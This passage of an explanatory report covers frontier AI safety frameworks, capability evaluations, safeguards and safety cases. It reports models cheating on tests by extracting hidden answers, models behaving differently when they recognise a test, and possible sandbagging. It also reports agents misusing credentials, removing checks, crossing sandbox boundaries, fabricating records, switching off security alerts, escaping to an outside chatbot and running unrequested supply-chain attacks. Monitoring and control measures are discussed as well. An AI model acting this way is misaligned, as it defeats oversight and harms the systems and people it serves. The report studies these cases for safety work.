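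Developers have also begun to act before they are sure that a model has reached a threshold. In August, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced that the company could not rule out Critical capability in its Astra model. In October, Google could not rule out that Gemini 4 Argon, without safeguards, was approaching its critical levels for cyber and biology, according to a report quoted in thezvi's *Gemini 4 Argon*. Acting on this kind of doubt reduces the harm from vague wording, because uncertainty then counts in favour of safeguards, but it works only if staff are willing to admit doubt. thezvi similarly thinks that overall judgements work in a company with a strong safety culture and fail in one that treats safety as a formality.

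### Thresholds for AI research

The three companies also set thresholds for models that speed up AI research, since faster research could bring every other danger sooner. A model reaches OpenAI's High level if it helps as much as giving every OpenAI researcher in 2024 a very good mid-career engineer as an assistant. It reaches Critical if it is a superhuman research scientist, or if OpenAI achieves a generation of improvement in a fifth of the time it took in 2024 and sustains that pace for several months.

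Google has one threshold for a model that can do the work of any of its AI research teams at about the same cost, and another for a model that has already been used to accelerate AI progress substantially beyond historical rates. Safeguards will be late if Google waits to confirm such an acceleration, so it relies on its alert thresholds for advance warning.

Anthropic also sets out two ways a model can cross its threshold. The first is that the model could replace all of the company's research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost. The second is that overall AI progress doubles in speed and the automation of research plausibly explains much of the doubling. In Anthropic's example, developers in a normal year use three times as much computing power and their methods become three times as efficient, for a combined gain of 9 times. Doubling the speed would fit two such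 years into one, for a gain of 9 × 9, or 81 times. Doubling researchers' productivity would probably produce a much smaller gain, because progress also depends on computing power.

In July 2026, Anthropic clarified that a model does not cross the threshold if AI tools only keep progress at its old pace, even if progress would have slowed sharply without them. Its reason is that the trend might simply continue, whereas the threshold is meant for runaway acceleration. This is a fair reading of that purpose, but it also means that AI systems could take over most of the research without crossing the threshold, as long as they could not replace all the staff and overall progress did not double. Anthropic also changed the wording in April, and it acknowledges that the threshold has been hard to define.

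### Six frameworks compared

Other developers divide the risks differently. Meta's *Advanced AI Scaling Framework* starts from catastrophic outcomes in three domains. One of these, loss of control, is new, according to Meta's *Scaling How We Build and Test Advanced AI*. xAI's *Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework* (2026) follows the EU code. In China, Shanghai AI Laboratory and the safety organisation Concordia AI published a framework in July 2025 with "yellow lines" for early warning and "red lines" for intolerable risk.

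| Framework | Cyber | Biology | AI research | Loss of control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, April 2025 | High: automates attacks on reasonably defended targets. Critical: finds and exploits unknown flaws in many well-defended systems unaided | High: helps novices make known agents. Critical: helps experts make a new one, or completes the work without people | High: worth an engineer to every researcher. Critical: fully automates AI research | No threshold; four research categories |
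| Anthropic, July 2026 | No threshold | CB-1: helps people with basic training. CB-2: replaces scarce experts on novel weapons | Replaces all research staff, or AI progress doubles in speed | Could plausibly carry out sabotage that makes a later catastrophe much likelier |
| Google DeepMind, April 2026 | Helps with high-impact attacks enough to add severe expected harm | Helps actors with low to medium resources enough to add severe expected harm; lower level for significant harm | Substantially accelerates progress, or automates any team's work | Lower level only: stealthy and aware enough that it might undermine human control |
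| Meta, 2026 | Threshold tied to catastrophic outcomes | Threshold tied to catastrophic outcomes | No separate domain | Threshold tied to catastrophic outcomes |
| xAI, June 2026 | Risk domain | Risk domain | No separate domain | Risk domain |
| Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI, July 2025 | Yellow and red lines | Yellow and red lines | Covers uncontrolled AI research | Covers deception, self-copying and collusion |

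All six cover biological weapons. They differ most over loss of control, where Anthropic's threshold depends partly on whether people rely heavily on an AI system and give it extensive access to sensitive assets. A company could therefore cross the threshold by giving an existing model more access.

### What a risk tolerance adds

A capability threshold describes what a model could do without safeguards. A risk tolerance is the amount of risk a developer will accept once safeguards are in place. Meta used both when it assessed its Muse Spark 1.1 model in July 2026. The *Muse Spark 1.1 Evaluation Report* (2026) states that without safeguards, Meta could not rule out "high" capability in biology and chemistry or in cybersecurity. Meta therefore added safeguards, and it released the model after judging that the remaining risk was "moderate or lower", which was within its tolerance.

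Most developers express their risk tolerance in words rather than numbers. OpenAI requires safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm, Google requires an "acceptable" level of remaining risk, and Anthropic asks for a strong argument that attackers will not become significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe. All three also take into account what competitors' models can already do, so the tolerated risk may rise if a rival is careless. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a commentary on the 2025 version, objects that the sections on safeguards do not say how sure the company has to be, and concludes that the framework "isn't much of a commitment". But OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) claims that the new version has stronger requirements for minimising risk. The framework does require a written report on how well each safeguard works and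 what risk remains, though it does not set a level at which the company's advisers must say no.

### A worked example

A number would give them one. Suppose a developer decides that its model may add at most a 1 in 10,000 chance per year of a biological attack that kills thousands of people. To turn this into a limit on the model's abilities, it has to make several assumptions, all invented here:

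- Ten groups a year seriously attempt such an attack, and all of them try to use this model.
- Without the model, each group has a 1 in 10,000 chance of success. The background risk is therefore about 1 in 1,000 a year.
- The groups succeed or fail independently of one another.
- The model does not encourage anyone else to try.
- The safeguards either stop a group from getting any help or fail completely.

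The added yearly risk is the number of groups, multiplied by the share that get past the safeguards, multiplied by the increase in each group's chance of success. With no safeguards, all ten groups get help, so the model can raise each group's chance by at most 1 in 100,000, from 10 in 100,000 to 11 in 100,000. If the safeguards stop nine groups in ten, the permitted increase is ten times as large.

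Nobody can measure a chance of 1 in 10,000 in a laboratory trial, so the developer needs one more assumption. Suppose an attack has four steps and an unaided group has a 10% chance of completing each, so its chance of completing all four is 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1, or 1 in 10,000. If the model helps equally with every step, the limits are as follows.

| Share of groups the safeguards stop | Highest tolerable chance of a successful attack, with the model's help | Compared with no help | Highest tolerable chance at each step |
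|---|---|---|---|
| None | 11 in 100,000 | 1.1 times | 10.2% |
| 90% | 20 in 100,000 | 2 times | 11.9% |
| 99% | 110 in 100,000 | 11 times | 18.2% |

The developer can now set a capability threshold. If it trusts its safeguards to stop 90% of groups, a model that raises novices' success rate at each step from 10% to more than about 12% is too capable to release. Because improvements at each step multiply, a model that doubled the rate at every step, to 20%, would make the whole attack 16 times as likely to succeed, which is too large an increase even with safeguards that stop 99% of groups.

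The answer depends heavily on the assumptions. If the model's reputation encouraged twenty more groups to try, they would add a risk of about 2 in 1,000 a year, twenty times the tolerance, even if the model gave them no useful help. The tolerance also covers only one developer. If ten developers each allowed themselves the same 1 in 10,000, together they could double the background risk.

### Whether developers should state a number

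Developers have reasons for avoiding numerical risk tolerances. Google says the science of assessing AI risk is still developing and that its assessments will often be partly subjective. Nobody knows how many groups will attempt an attack next year, so a precise-looking tolerance could give false confidence in a guess. Anthropic says its risk reports quantify risk, but its policy sets no numerical limit on that risk.

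Developers who set a risk tolerance without numbers still have to guess how likely the harm is. Two executives can agree that a risk is "acceptable" while one is thinking of 1 in 1,000 and the other of 1 in a million, and they may never find out that they disagree. A developer could instead publish a range, along with the assumptions behind it, and let biologists and security services say which assumptions are wrong.

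A developer setting a risk tolerance has to choose the right kind of number. xAI's *Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework* (2025) says it sets out quantitative thresholds and metrics. A limit on a test score, such as how often a model answers dangerous questions, is easy to check. It becomes a risk tolerance only when the developer also estimates how much harm a model with that score would likely cause.

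## Measuring whether a model has crossed a threshold

Capability thresholds describe harm in the real world, such as a novice making a known biological agent with a model's help. Developers can't test for that directly, because somebody would have to make the agent. Instead, they rely on capability evaluations, which test whether a model can do something that would make severe harm easier, and judge from the results whether the model has crossed the threshold.

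### From a threat to a decision

Evaluators first work out with specialists how an attack would proceed and where most attackers would fail. They then write safe tasks that demand the same skills. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025) describes a typical test of a system that browses the web and runs code for its users. OpenAI adapted 108 questions about common laboratory protocols. Each question contained a protocol with a serious error added and described what went wrong in the laboratory. The model had to explain how to fix the procedure.

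The next step is to draw out the model's best performance, which evaluators call elicitation. Attackers can get around refusals, so developers test a version that rarely refuses. They also give it tools such as a web browser, try different prompts and allow several attempts. The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025) advises developers to match this effort to what likely attackers could manage. It also recommends leaving a margin, because people often find better ways of using a model in the months after its release. OpenAI treats its results as a lower bound on what a model can do.

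Evaluators also need a baseline to compare a model's score with. For the protocol questions, OpenAI recruited 19 scientists with PhDs and more than a year of laboratory experience. The median scientist scored 42%, the group's consensus answers scored 54%, and every model scored below both. Such a baseline depends on how much time the scientists had, whether they could look things up and how hard they tried. Evaluators can also compare people who use the model with people who have only a search engine, which measures more directly how much the model helps.

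Finally, someone has to decide whether the scores mean that the model has crossed the threshold. The Frontier Model Forum calls this one of the hardest parts, and OpenAI's results illustrate the difficulty. On a second test, which covered know-how that people usually gain only by working in a laboratory, every model beat the score of a scientist at the 80th percentile (63%), but none reached the experts' consensus score (80%). No formula determines whether a model has crossed the threshold if it scores below the experts on one test and above most of them on another. Some developers write down in advance how they will interpret each result, which makes it harder to dismiss an unwelcome score. But evaluators often discover a test's flaws only while running it, and may then have good reasons to depart from the plan.

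### Three ways to design an assessment

The Forum's report describes three common designs. A relative capability assessment compares a new model with one the developer has already judged safe. If the new model scores consistently lower on biology benchmarks, for example, the developer can conclude that it is unlikely to add risk. Most of the tests are automated, so the assessment takes only days. This is a sensible way to clear a small or specialised model, but it is little use for a model that outscores all its predecessors, which is the kind frontier developers most need to assess.

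A bottleneck assessment tests whether a model removes a particular obstacle to an attack. If specialists believe that novices usually fail at laboratory work, evaluators might test whether the model can diagnose a failed experiment as well as a virologist. A model that clearly can't do this leaves the obstacle in place. The assessment takes from a few days to a couple of weeks. Its reliability depends on whether the specialists chose the right obstacle, and it can miss the risk from an attacker who combines two models, one that generates good ideas and another that is good at carrying them out.

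In a threat simulation assessment, people or AI agents work through a large part of an attack using safe substitutes. Evaluators might give novices a series of laboratory tasks, let half of them use the model, and compare how many in each group finish. For a cyber threat, they might have an agent attack an imitation of a company's network. The result doesn't depend on evaluators picking the right obstacle to test. However, volunteers get a stocked laboratory and clear instructions that a real attacker would lack, and the studies are so expensive that the Frontier Model Forum suggests running them periodically instead of for every release.

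Developers can begin with the least demanding test design and move to a more demanding one when the result is unclear, but they often run several at once.

### Showing danger and ruling it out

It is much easier to show that a model has a dangerous ability than to show that it lacks one. If an agent breaks into the imitation network even once, without exploiting a flaw in the test, that shows it has the ability. If it fails, it might lack the ability, or it might have had a poor prompt, a missing tool or bad luck.

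When models failed easy tests by a wide margin, developers could use the results to rule out danger. A model that can't answer an undergraduate's questions about virology probably can't coach a novice through making a virus. By 2025, models were beating many specialists on written tests, so developers could no longer rule out danger this way. The high scores didn't prove that the models were dangerous either, because answering questions about laboratory work is different from getting a novice to do it.

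OpenAI had to decide what to do about this when it launched ChatGPT agent in July 2025. On ten very hard biology questions that required a thorough search of the literature, the agent got four right, while OpenAI's earlier o3 model averaged 1.5. SecureBio, which ran the test, had picked questions that o3 usually got wrong, so the comparison probably overstates the improvement. Seven experts also spent three to five hours each with a version that did not refuse requests. They thought it could significantly help people who already had laboratory experience, such as graduate students, but that novices would still need practical skills and judgement. The model also made mistakes that could set even a semi-experienced person back by months.

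OpenAI concluded that it had no definitive evidence that the model had reached its High threshold, but it treated the model as High anyway and switched on the safeguards for that level. It explained that its previous models had already been close to the threshold, and that further small gains could add up to crossing it. According to Transformer's *OpenAI hits the biorisk alarm with Agent*, this was the first time OpenAI had treated a launch as High in biology.

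Anthropic had already made a similar choice for Claude Opus 4, applying its ASL-3 protections before it finished assessing whether the model needed them. Its policy at the time required stronger protections if a model reached a threshold, or if the company had not yet determined that the model was far enough below it. Anthropic said it might relax the protections if Opus 4 turned out not to need them.

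In both decisions, the companies were weighing two possible errors, not concluding that the model was dangerous. If they wrongly treated a model as safe, they might contribute to a mass killing, whereas wrongly treating it as dangerous would make them spend money on unnecessary safeguards and frustrate some honest biologists. When the evidence is this unclear, it is clearly better to risk the second error.

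A drawback of precaution is that a developer with safeguards already in place has less reason to pay for a study to settle whether its model has crossed the threshold. It may then know too little about its models when they approach the next threshold, where the safeguards cost more. OpenAI repeated the precautionary wording for GPT-5, but by November 2026 it had determined that its GPT-6.2 models "meet" the High threshold in biology, according to the system card quoted in thezvi's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*.

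### What thirty failures can prove

Statistics explain part of the difficulty of ruling danger out. Suppose a model has a probability *p* of completing an attack in any one run, and the runs are independent. The chance that *n* runs all fail is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound on the success rate is the value of *p* at which a clean sheet would still happen 5% of the time:

(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking the natural logarithm of both sides gives *n* × ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. When *p* is small, ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p*, so the upper bound is about 3/*n*.

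Thirty failures in a row are compatible with a success rate as high as about 10%, and 300 failures with a rate as high as about 1%. To show that the rate is below 1 in 10,000, evaluators would need about 30,000 runs without a success.

OpenAI ran ChatGPT agent 30 times, without hints, against a simulated network of a small online shop, and it never completed the attack. The exact one-sided 95% upper bound on its success rate is therefore 9.5%. If the true rate were that high, an attacker who tried 12 times would have about a 70% chance of succeeding at least once. OpenAI had other evidence that the true rate was much lower. The agent usually found the first two servers and then got stuck, and it still failed when the evaluators gave it a rough plan. Evaluators can learn more by recording how far each run gets than by only counting failures.

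The 3/*n* rule also assumes that runs are independent, which is rarely true of evaluation runs. Suppose the 30 runs consist of ten attempts at each of three tasks. If the model lacks a skill that one task requires, all ten attempts will fail for the same reason, and the last nine add almost no information. In the extreme case, where all attempts at the same task have the same result, the evaluators have only three independent trials, and the upper bound rises to 63%. A shared prompt or a fault in the test software can also make runs fail together across every task.

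OpenAI acknowledges that its published margins of error can be too narrow. It calculates them by resampling the model's attempts at each problem, which captures chance variation on those problems but not how much the result would change with different ones. The margins are especially likely to be too narrow when a model almost always fails or almost always succeeds. If every attempt fails, for example, every resample fails too, and the calculated margin is zero.

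More runs can't fix a bad set-up, either. If evaluators give a model the wrong tools, even thirty thousand failures won't show that it would fail with the right ones.

### A laboratory trial with novices

In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) directly tested whether AI models help novices in a laboratory. They recruited 153 people with almost no laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates, and randomly assigned 77 to use AI models and the internet and 76 to use the internet alone. Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, the participants worked without human guidance on tasks that resemble the steps for building a virus from its genetic sequence. The models ran without their usual safety filters, and the assessors did not know which group had produced each sample.

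The main measure was how many people completed three core tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing a harmless virus. Four of the 77 people with AI did so (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%). A difference of one person is no evidence that the models made novices worse at these tasks.

The trial also doesn't show that the models were useless. The researchers had expected about 19% of participants to succeed without AI and 40% with it, but so few succeeded in either group that the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling in the odds of success. The AI group did better on four of the five individual tasks, including growing cells (69% against 55%), though none of these differences was statistically significant in the full sample. At almost every intermediate step, more of the AI group also got that far.

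Hong and colleagues later pooled the results from all five tasks in a Bayesian model and estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% range from 0.74 to 2.62 times. This suggests that AI gave a modest benefit, or possibly none. They chose this analysis after the trial, so it deserves less weight than the planned comparison, but it makes better use of the data.

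That is still too vague for some decisions. In the previous section's invented example, a developer whose safeguards stopped 90% of attackers could tolerate a model that doubled each group's chance of success. For the three core tasks together, Hong and colleagues estimate a multiplier of 1.32, with a range from 0.69 to 2.35. The best estimate is below the developer's limit of 2, but the range extends above it, so the two-month trial would not have settled whether the model was within the limit, even if the tasks had matched a real attack exactly.

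The trial is weaker evidence about newer models. Participants worked mostly with models from the first half of 2025, and GPT-5 was available only for the last two weeks. The models often gave wrong DNA sequences and recommended the wrong materials, which a better model might not do. But participants in both groups rated YouTube as their most helpful resource, which suggests that they needed to see how to do things, and a model that scores higher on written tests may not help much with that. Hong and colleagues warn against using their result as a worst-case estimate. It is best used as a baseline for repeating the trial with newer models and with people who have more practice using them.

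### Saturated tests and cheating

Automated tests are much quicker than laboratory trials, but they become saturated as models improve. A test is saturated when the leading models all score close to the maximum. It then can't show how far a model's abilities extend beyond the test, or whether a new model is more dangerous than the last.

Evaluators respond by writing harder tests, but the new scores can't be compared with older ones. When OpenAI replaced its set of hacking challenges in 2025, models scored roughly 30–50% lower on the new set. OpenAI had to rerun two older models to compare them with ChatGPT agent, which performed about the same. Evaluators can also use long tasks with partial credit, which leave more room for scores to rise.

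METR (2026) ran into a different problem in June, when it tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on software tasks. METR wanted to find the model's 50% time horizon, the length of task it completes half the time, with length measured by how long a skilled person would need. But the model cheated more often than any public model METR had tested with the same set-up. METR defines cheating as exploiting a bug in the test or using a method that the task forbids. In one task, GPT-5.6 Sol extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer.

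The estimate depended almost entirely on how METR scored these attempts.

| How METR treats cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Counts it as failure, its usual method | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leaves those attempts out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Counts it as success | Over 270 hours | Beyond the range the tasks can measure |

METR does not consider any of these figures a robust measurement. According to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*, the longest tasks take a person about a day, so an estimate of 270 hours is an extrapolation far beyond anything METR tested. Excluding the attempts in which the model cheated removed all the data for several of the long tasks that would have been most informative.

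How to score cheating depends on which ability the threshold covers. If the worry is that a model could take over AI research, a model that finds the answer sheet has not shown that it can do the research. But it may have been able to do the work honestly, so counting every such attempt as a failure could understate its ability. If the worry is hacking, finding a hole in the test software is evidence of that ability.

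METR still concluded that GPT-5.6 Sol did not reach OpenAI's Critical threshold for AI self-improvement. It relied on other benchmark scores that OpenAI supplied and on the long-term trend in AI capabilities, which together suggested that the model was not far ahead of its rivals. Relying on this kind of evidence is reasonable when a model is well short of a threshold, but the case would be much weaker close to one, because a trend can't reveal a sudden jump in capabilities, which is one of the things evaluators are looking for.

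METR found it somewhat reassuring that the cheating was open, since this suggested that OpenAI would also notice worse behaviour. It said it might worry more about a future model that misbehaved much less, because that model might only be better at avoiding detection.

### Models that recognise a test

A model shows evaluation awareness when it recognises that it is in a test. Evaluators can measure this by counting how often the model mentions being tested, or by asking it to tell test transcripts from transcripts of real use. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026) uses both methods. Both can miss evaluation awareness, because a model may recognise a test without mentioning it.

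A model's recognition that it is being tested matters if it changes what the model does. For capability thresholds, the main concern is sandbagging, or deliberate underperformance. In its April 2025 report, the Frontier Model Forum did not think that models yet posed a significant risk of sandbagging unprompted. Kumari's *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable* describes how Anthropic took the possibility more seriously in its 2026 risk report. A model might underperform because somebody instructed it to, or to improve its chances of release.

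Most of the evidence so far comes from tests of behaviour, and the effect doesn't always make models look safer. Joy Hsu and Sam Arnesen compared how often six OpenAI models, working as agents, respected warnings in a test and in similar cases from real programming work. All six did so less often in the test, by between 10 and 37 percentage points, according to Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026). The results seemed to depend on what the models guessed the test was for. Models that guessed correctly respected the warning 61% of the time. Those that thought the test was about resisting malicious instructions did so only 23% of the time, perhaps because they took the warning for one of those instructions. Although the test cases only approximately matched the real ones, the test was still useful for comparing models. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment*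 points out that models that scored better in it also tended to behave better in real use.

An informal experiment in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) found the opposite effect. It gave Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 a task with a tempting shortcut, which the model took in 34% of runs, but in only 7% when the prompt began by stating that the task was part of a benchmark. The same sentence barely affected the previous version. peralice calls the results very tentative, but the experiment took only a couple of days, and developers could use the method far more widely. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) criticises Anthropic for reporting how often its Claude Mythos 5.2 model shows evaluation awareness while saying little about how much this changes its behaviour. The criticism is fair, because a developer needs to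 know the size and direction of the effect to correct a score.

Evaluators mostly try to make their tests more realistic. They can give the model the same instructions and tools it has in real use, or replay a real working session and add the test at the end, as *Improving Evaluation Realism with Inference-Time Compute and Deployment Scaffolds* (2026) describes. They have to keep improving the tests because a newer model may detect inconsistencies that its predecessor did not. OpenAI also checks test results against behaviour in real use and has AI agents search for failures that its fixed tests miss.

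Observing real use is a poor way to check for dangerous capabilities, because the first evidence could be an attack. Evaluators can instead investigate unexpectedly low scores, compare results across different tests, and read the model's reasoning for signs that it is deliberately underperforming. They can also train the model briefly on similar tasks. If its score then rises sharply, it probably had most of the ability already.

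Evaluators sometimes can't reach a conclusion about a model. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) cites an outside evaluator that declined to assess whether a frontier model was misaligned, because the model mentioned being tested so often that the evaluator considered the results unreliable.

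## Choosing safeguards and arguing that they are enough

When a developer decides that a model has crossed a threshold, or can't rule it out, the developer has to choose safeguards and explain why it trusts them. The right safeguard depends on where the harm would come from. A filter on biology questions is meant to stop customers from getting help with a weapon, and a sealed test environment is meant to stop an agent from breaking out, but neither protects against the other risk.

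### What a threshold sets off

Developers mostly rely on refusals and filters to prevent people from misusing a model. A filter (also called a classifier) is a separate program that checks requests and answers and blocks the dangerous ones. It may catch a user who has got past the model's refusals. But the filter runs on the developer's servers, so a thief who copies the model's weights gets a model with no filter.

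Filters also block honest people. A security engineer testing her own company's network asks many of the same questions as an attacker, so a filter that screens only the questions may block both. Developers therefore vet some users and give them broader access. OpenAI offers stronger capabilities to approved security defenders through a programme called Daybreak and to approved life scientists through one called Rosalind, and Anthropic exempts trusted users from some of its filters. Vetting fails if an attacker steals an approved user's account or if an approved user misuses the access.

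Anthropic recommends stricter security for model weights as models become more dangerous. For models that could help people with basic training make known chemical or biological weapons, it recommends guarding against opportunistic thieves with precautions such as central control over the outside software that staff install. For models that could automate AI research, it recommends security against the strongest plausible attackers, including well-resourced states, and limits on insiders so that even the chief executive cannot get around the company's rules on using the model. Anthropic does not promise to reach that standard alone.

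If the danger is the model's own behaviour, developers use isolation and monitoring. Isolation limits the files, tools and networks an agent can reach. Monitoring means that people or other AI models watch what the agent does and step in when something looks wrong.

### Four layers at three stages

OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November 2026, explains how the company combines these measures. The fullest press account, 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), describes four layers:

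- alignment, which means training the model to behave as its developers intend
- security and isolation
- blocking safeguards, which judge users' requests and the model's actions and stop the dangerous ones
- monitoring and response

OpenAI changes the emphasis as more people use the model. Before a model moves to the next stage, a safety review must assess both the model and its safeguards.

| Stage | How people use the model | Main protections |
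|---|---|---|
| Research | Researchers train and test it in isolated environments | Isolation and monitoring |
| Internal deployment | Staff use it for real work outside those environments | Alignment, filters and monitoring |
| External deployment | Customers use it | Alignment, filters and later investigation of misuse |

During research, OpenAI relies on isolation because it does not think alignment alone can yet prevent harm. Many research models have not finished their safety training. Researchers also run larger experiments than the public does, including one in which 10,000 agents worked on a mathematical problem, and nobody checks most of the agents' actions individually. OpenAI uses three barriers: a sandbox that restricts what the model may do, a virtual machine that separates its work from the underlying computer, and a network boundary that cuts the whole cluster off from the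 internet.

Internal deployment removes much of that isolation. The model can reach the internet and the company's Slack messages, source code and infrastructure, so a mistake can damage the systems OpenAI uses to build and run its products. OpenAI first tests the model's alignment and how easy it is to monitor. For example, a model that writes out its intention to cheat while reasoning is easier to monitor than one that doesn't. Staff then use the model with the same cyber and biology filters that customers get.

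Before external deployment, OpenAI runs more alignment tests, attacks its own safeguards and, for its most capable models, brings in outside testers. After release, AI agents and staff look for patterns of misuse across accounts. Someone who splits an attack into twenty innocent-looking questions might get each one past the filter, but an investigator who sees them all is more likely to recognise the plan.

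Several layers of safeguards are better than one, but they protect much less than they seem to if one weakness can defeat them all. Suppose each of the four layers stops 90% of dangerous actions. If the layers fail independently, 1 dangerous action in 10,000 gets through. But if 1% of dangerous actions involve something that disables every layer, such as a stolen administrator's account, about 1 in 100 gets through.

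OpenAI's July incident involved a shared weakness of this kind. Its agents reached the internet and exchanged messages with agents they were supposed to be separated from, both through the same internal service, which supplied software packages. In September, a model in training reached an outside chatbot through a misconfigured part of the network. OpenAI rightly responded by adding blocks in two independent layers.

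### What tests of safeguards have found

Developers test safeguards mainly by attacking them. Anthropic tests its filters with "red teams", people whose job is to find weaknesses, and pays outsiders who report jailbreaks. It plans to improve its own red team until that team finds more potential jailbreaks than all the outsiders combined. Anthropic won't guarantee that it will always meet its standard for known chemical and biological weapons, because attackers keep adapting.

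OpenAI tests its isolation by having groups of its strongest models try to break out. The September incident was a harsher test because the model did get out, and monitoring raised an alert within 15 minutes. This is encouraging, but it does not show how often monitoring fails, because a breach that nobody noticed would not appear in the record.

OpenAI tests alignment by giving "auditor" agents a lot of computing power to search for situations in which a model misbehaves. The auditors have found models using other people's credentials, removing checks that blocked their progress and trying to cross sandbox boundaries to recover lost data. Some models invented replacement records without telling the user. Because the auditors keep changing the task until something goes wrong, their findings show what a model can do under pressure but are weak evidence of how often it misbehaves in ordinary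 work.

Ordinary work has exposed other problems. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model trained for long tasks that failed in new ways once a limited number of staff began using it. Existing tests had missed these failures, so OpenAI paused access and used them to write new tests and improve the safeguards. In another case, a user told an agent not to send Slack messages, and the agent switched off security alerts because it took the instruction to include them.

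Internal deployment is therefore partly a test, although it runs on systems the company depends on. The test is incomplete because when a filter stops an action, OpenAI does not learn what the model would have done next, and rare failures may not appear for months.

### From a warning to a release: GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI's release of its Astra model combined these safeguards. On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out that Astra had reached Critical, the top cyber threshold in its framework. The judgement was preliminary, but OpenAI acted on it immediately. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI locks down Astra over potential critical cyber capabilities*, the company used isolated test environments, restricted Astra's access to networks and tools, strengthened the encryption of its weights and added monitoring. It paused any work on Astra that did not meet the new requirements.

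Later in August, OpenAI required its strictest security for all work involving Astra or other cyber models. Many tasks had to wait until staff could move them to more secure systems, and safety and alignment work went first.

On 1 September, OpenAI classified Astra as Critical, the first of its models to reach that level. OpenAI had begun adding the safeguards that a Critical model needs during development while it was still unsure whether Astra was one. If it had waited until it was sure, it would have spent most of August developing a Critical model with weaker protection.

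Astra's rollout began on 3 September, 27 days after the first announcement. The public version refuses advanced cyber requests, and Axios's *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reported that only a small group of testers would get the full capabilities. OpenAI could therefore sell Astra for ordinary programming and research without giving everyone access to its most dangerous capabilities.

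OpenAI had promised to ask government agencies and independent safety organisations to test Astra's cyber capabilities before release. The UK AI Security Institute tested a pre-release version with the cyber filters switched off. In a simulation, Astra attacked targets outside its assignment by tampering with software that other organisations install, which is known as a supply-chain attack. It did this in 29.2% of runs, compared with 6.3% for the older GPT-5.6 Sol, according to The Next Web's *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* (2026).

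These figures measure how much protection remains without filters, so they are not failure rates for the filtered version that customers use. On this test, Astra was more than four times as likely as its predecessor to misbehave. This is a particular problem for vetted access, because OpenAI can check that a security engineer is honest, but the attack in the simulation did not need a dishonest user. An approved customer who gets the model with weaker filters therefore still needs isolation and monitoring.

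Anthropic restricted the release of Claude Mythos Preview as a whole, while OpenAI released Astra widely and restricted some of its functions. Restricting a whole model is safer if the developer doubts its filters, because people without access cannot try to get around them, but it also denies those people the model's harmless uses. Restricting functions keeps many of those uses available, but it depends on filters detecting dangerous requests however users phrase them. A developer could reasonably start with a restricted release and widen it as evidence about the filters builds up.

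### Claim, argument and evidence

Developers can write a safety case to explain why their safeguards are enough, rather than only list them. Other industries with dangerous products use the same method. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) defines a safety case as a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough in a given setting. The developer writes the case before a major decision, a reviewer examines it, and the decision-makers read both the case and the review. They assume that the system is unsafe until the case persuades them otherwise.

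Safety cases spread after accidents between the 1960s and the 1980s in industries such as energy, petrochemicals and transport. Until then, companies had mostly shown that their designs followed specific rules. Critics objected that a company could follow every rule without thinking through how its system might fail.

An AI developer can follow its safety framework exactly and still release a dangerous model if the framework's thresholds are too high. Buhl and colleagues therefore argue that a safety case has to justify the framework too. A developer that argues a model is safe because it stays below a threshold must explain why models below that threshold are safe.

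In an early safety case, a developer can argue that its AI model could not cause a catastrophe even if it tried. This is the simplest argument, but it no longer works once a model crosses the relevant capability threshold. The developer then has to argue that its safeguards work or that the model won't use its dangerous abilities, and both are harder to show.

In an invented example, a developer wants 500 of its engineers to use a new coding agent on the company's own software for three months. The developer's main claim is that the agent is very unlikely to do serious damage to anyone's systems in that time. Four smaller claims support this main claim.

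| Claim | Argument | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| The agent can't reach other systems | It has no internet access and no passwords for them | Engineers and other agents spent two weeks trying to get out and failed |
| It rarely attempts anything harmful | It behaved well in realistic work | No harmful action in 3,000 replayed work sessions |
| Monitoring catches most harmful actions | A second model checks every change before it takes effect | It caught 190 of 200 harmful changes that staff had planted |
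| Staff can undo what monitoring misses | The company keeps every earlier version of its software | Staff restored the software in all ten drills |

Together, the rows support the main claim less well than they appear to. If each engineer runs 20 sessions a day for 60 working days, the total will be 600,000 sessions. By the 3/*n* rule, 3,000 sessions without a harmful action are compatible with a rate as high as 1 in 1,000, or 600 harmful actions in three months. Monitoring missed 5% of the planted changes, so it might miss 30 of the 600.

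The case therefore depends heavily on the last row. Restoring old software is easy once somebody knows it's necessary, but the drills didn't test what happens if a harmful change goes unnoticed for a month. A reviewer could ask for a smaller trial. With 20 engineers, the same assumptions give 24,000 sessions and up to 24 harmful actions, of which monitoring would miss about one.

The calculation assumes that the agent behaves the same way in replayed sessions as in real ones, and that its own harmful changes would be as easy to spot as the ones staff planted. A good case states such assumptions and what would make it invalid. This one would no longer hold if, for example, the company gave the agent a web browser.

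### OpenAI's safety cases for training

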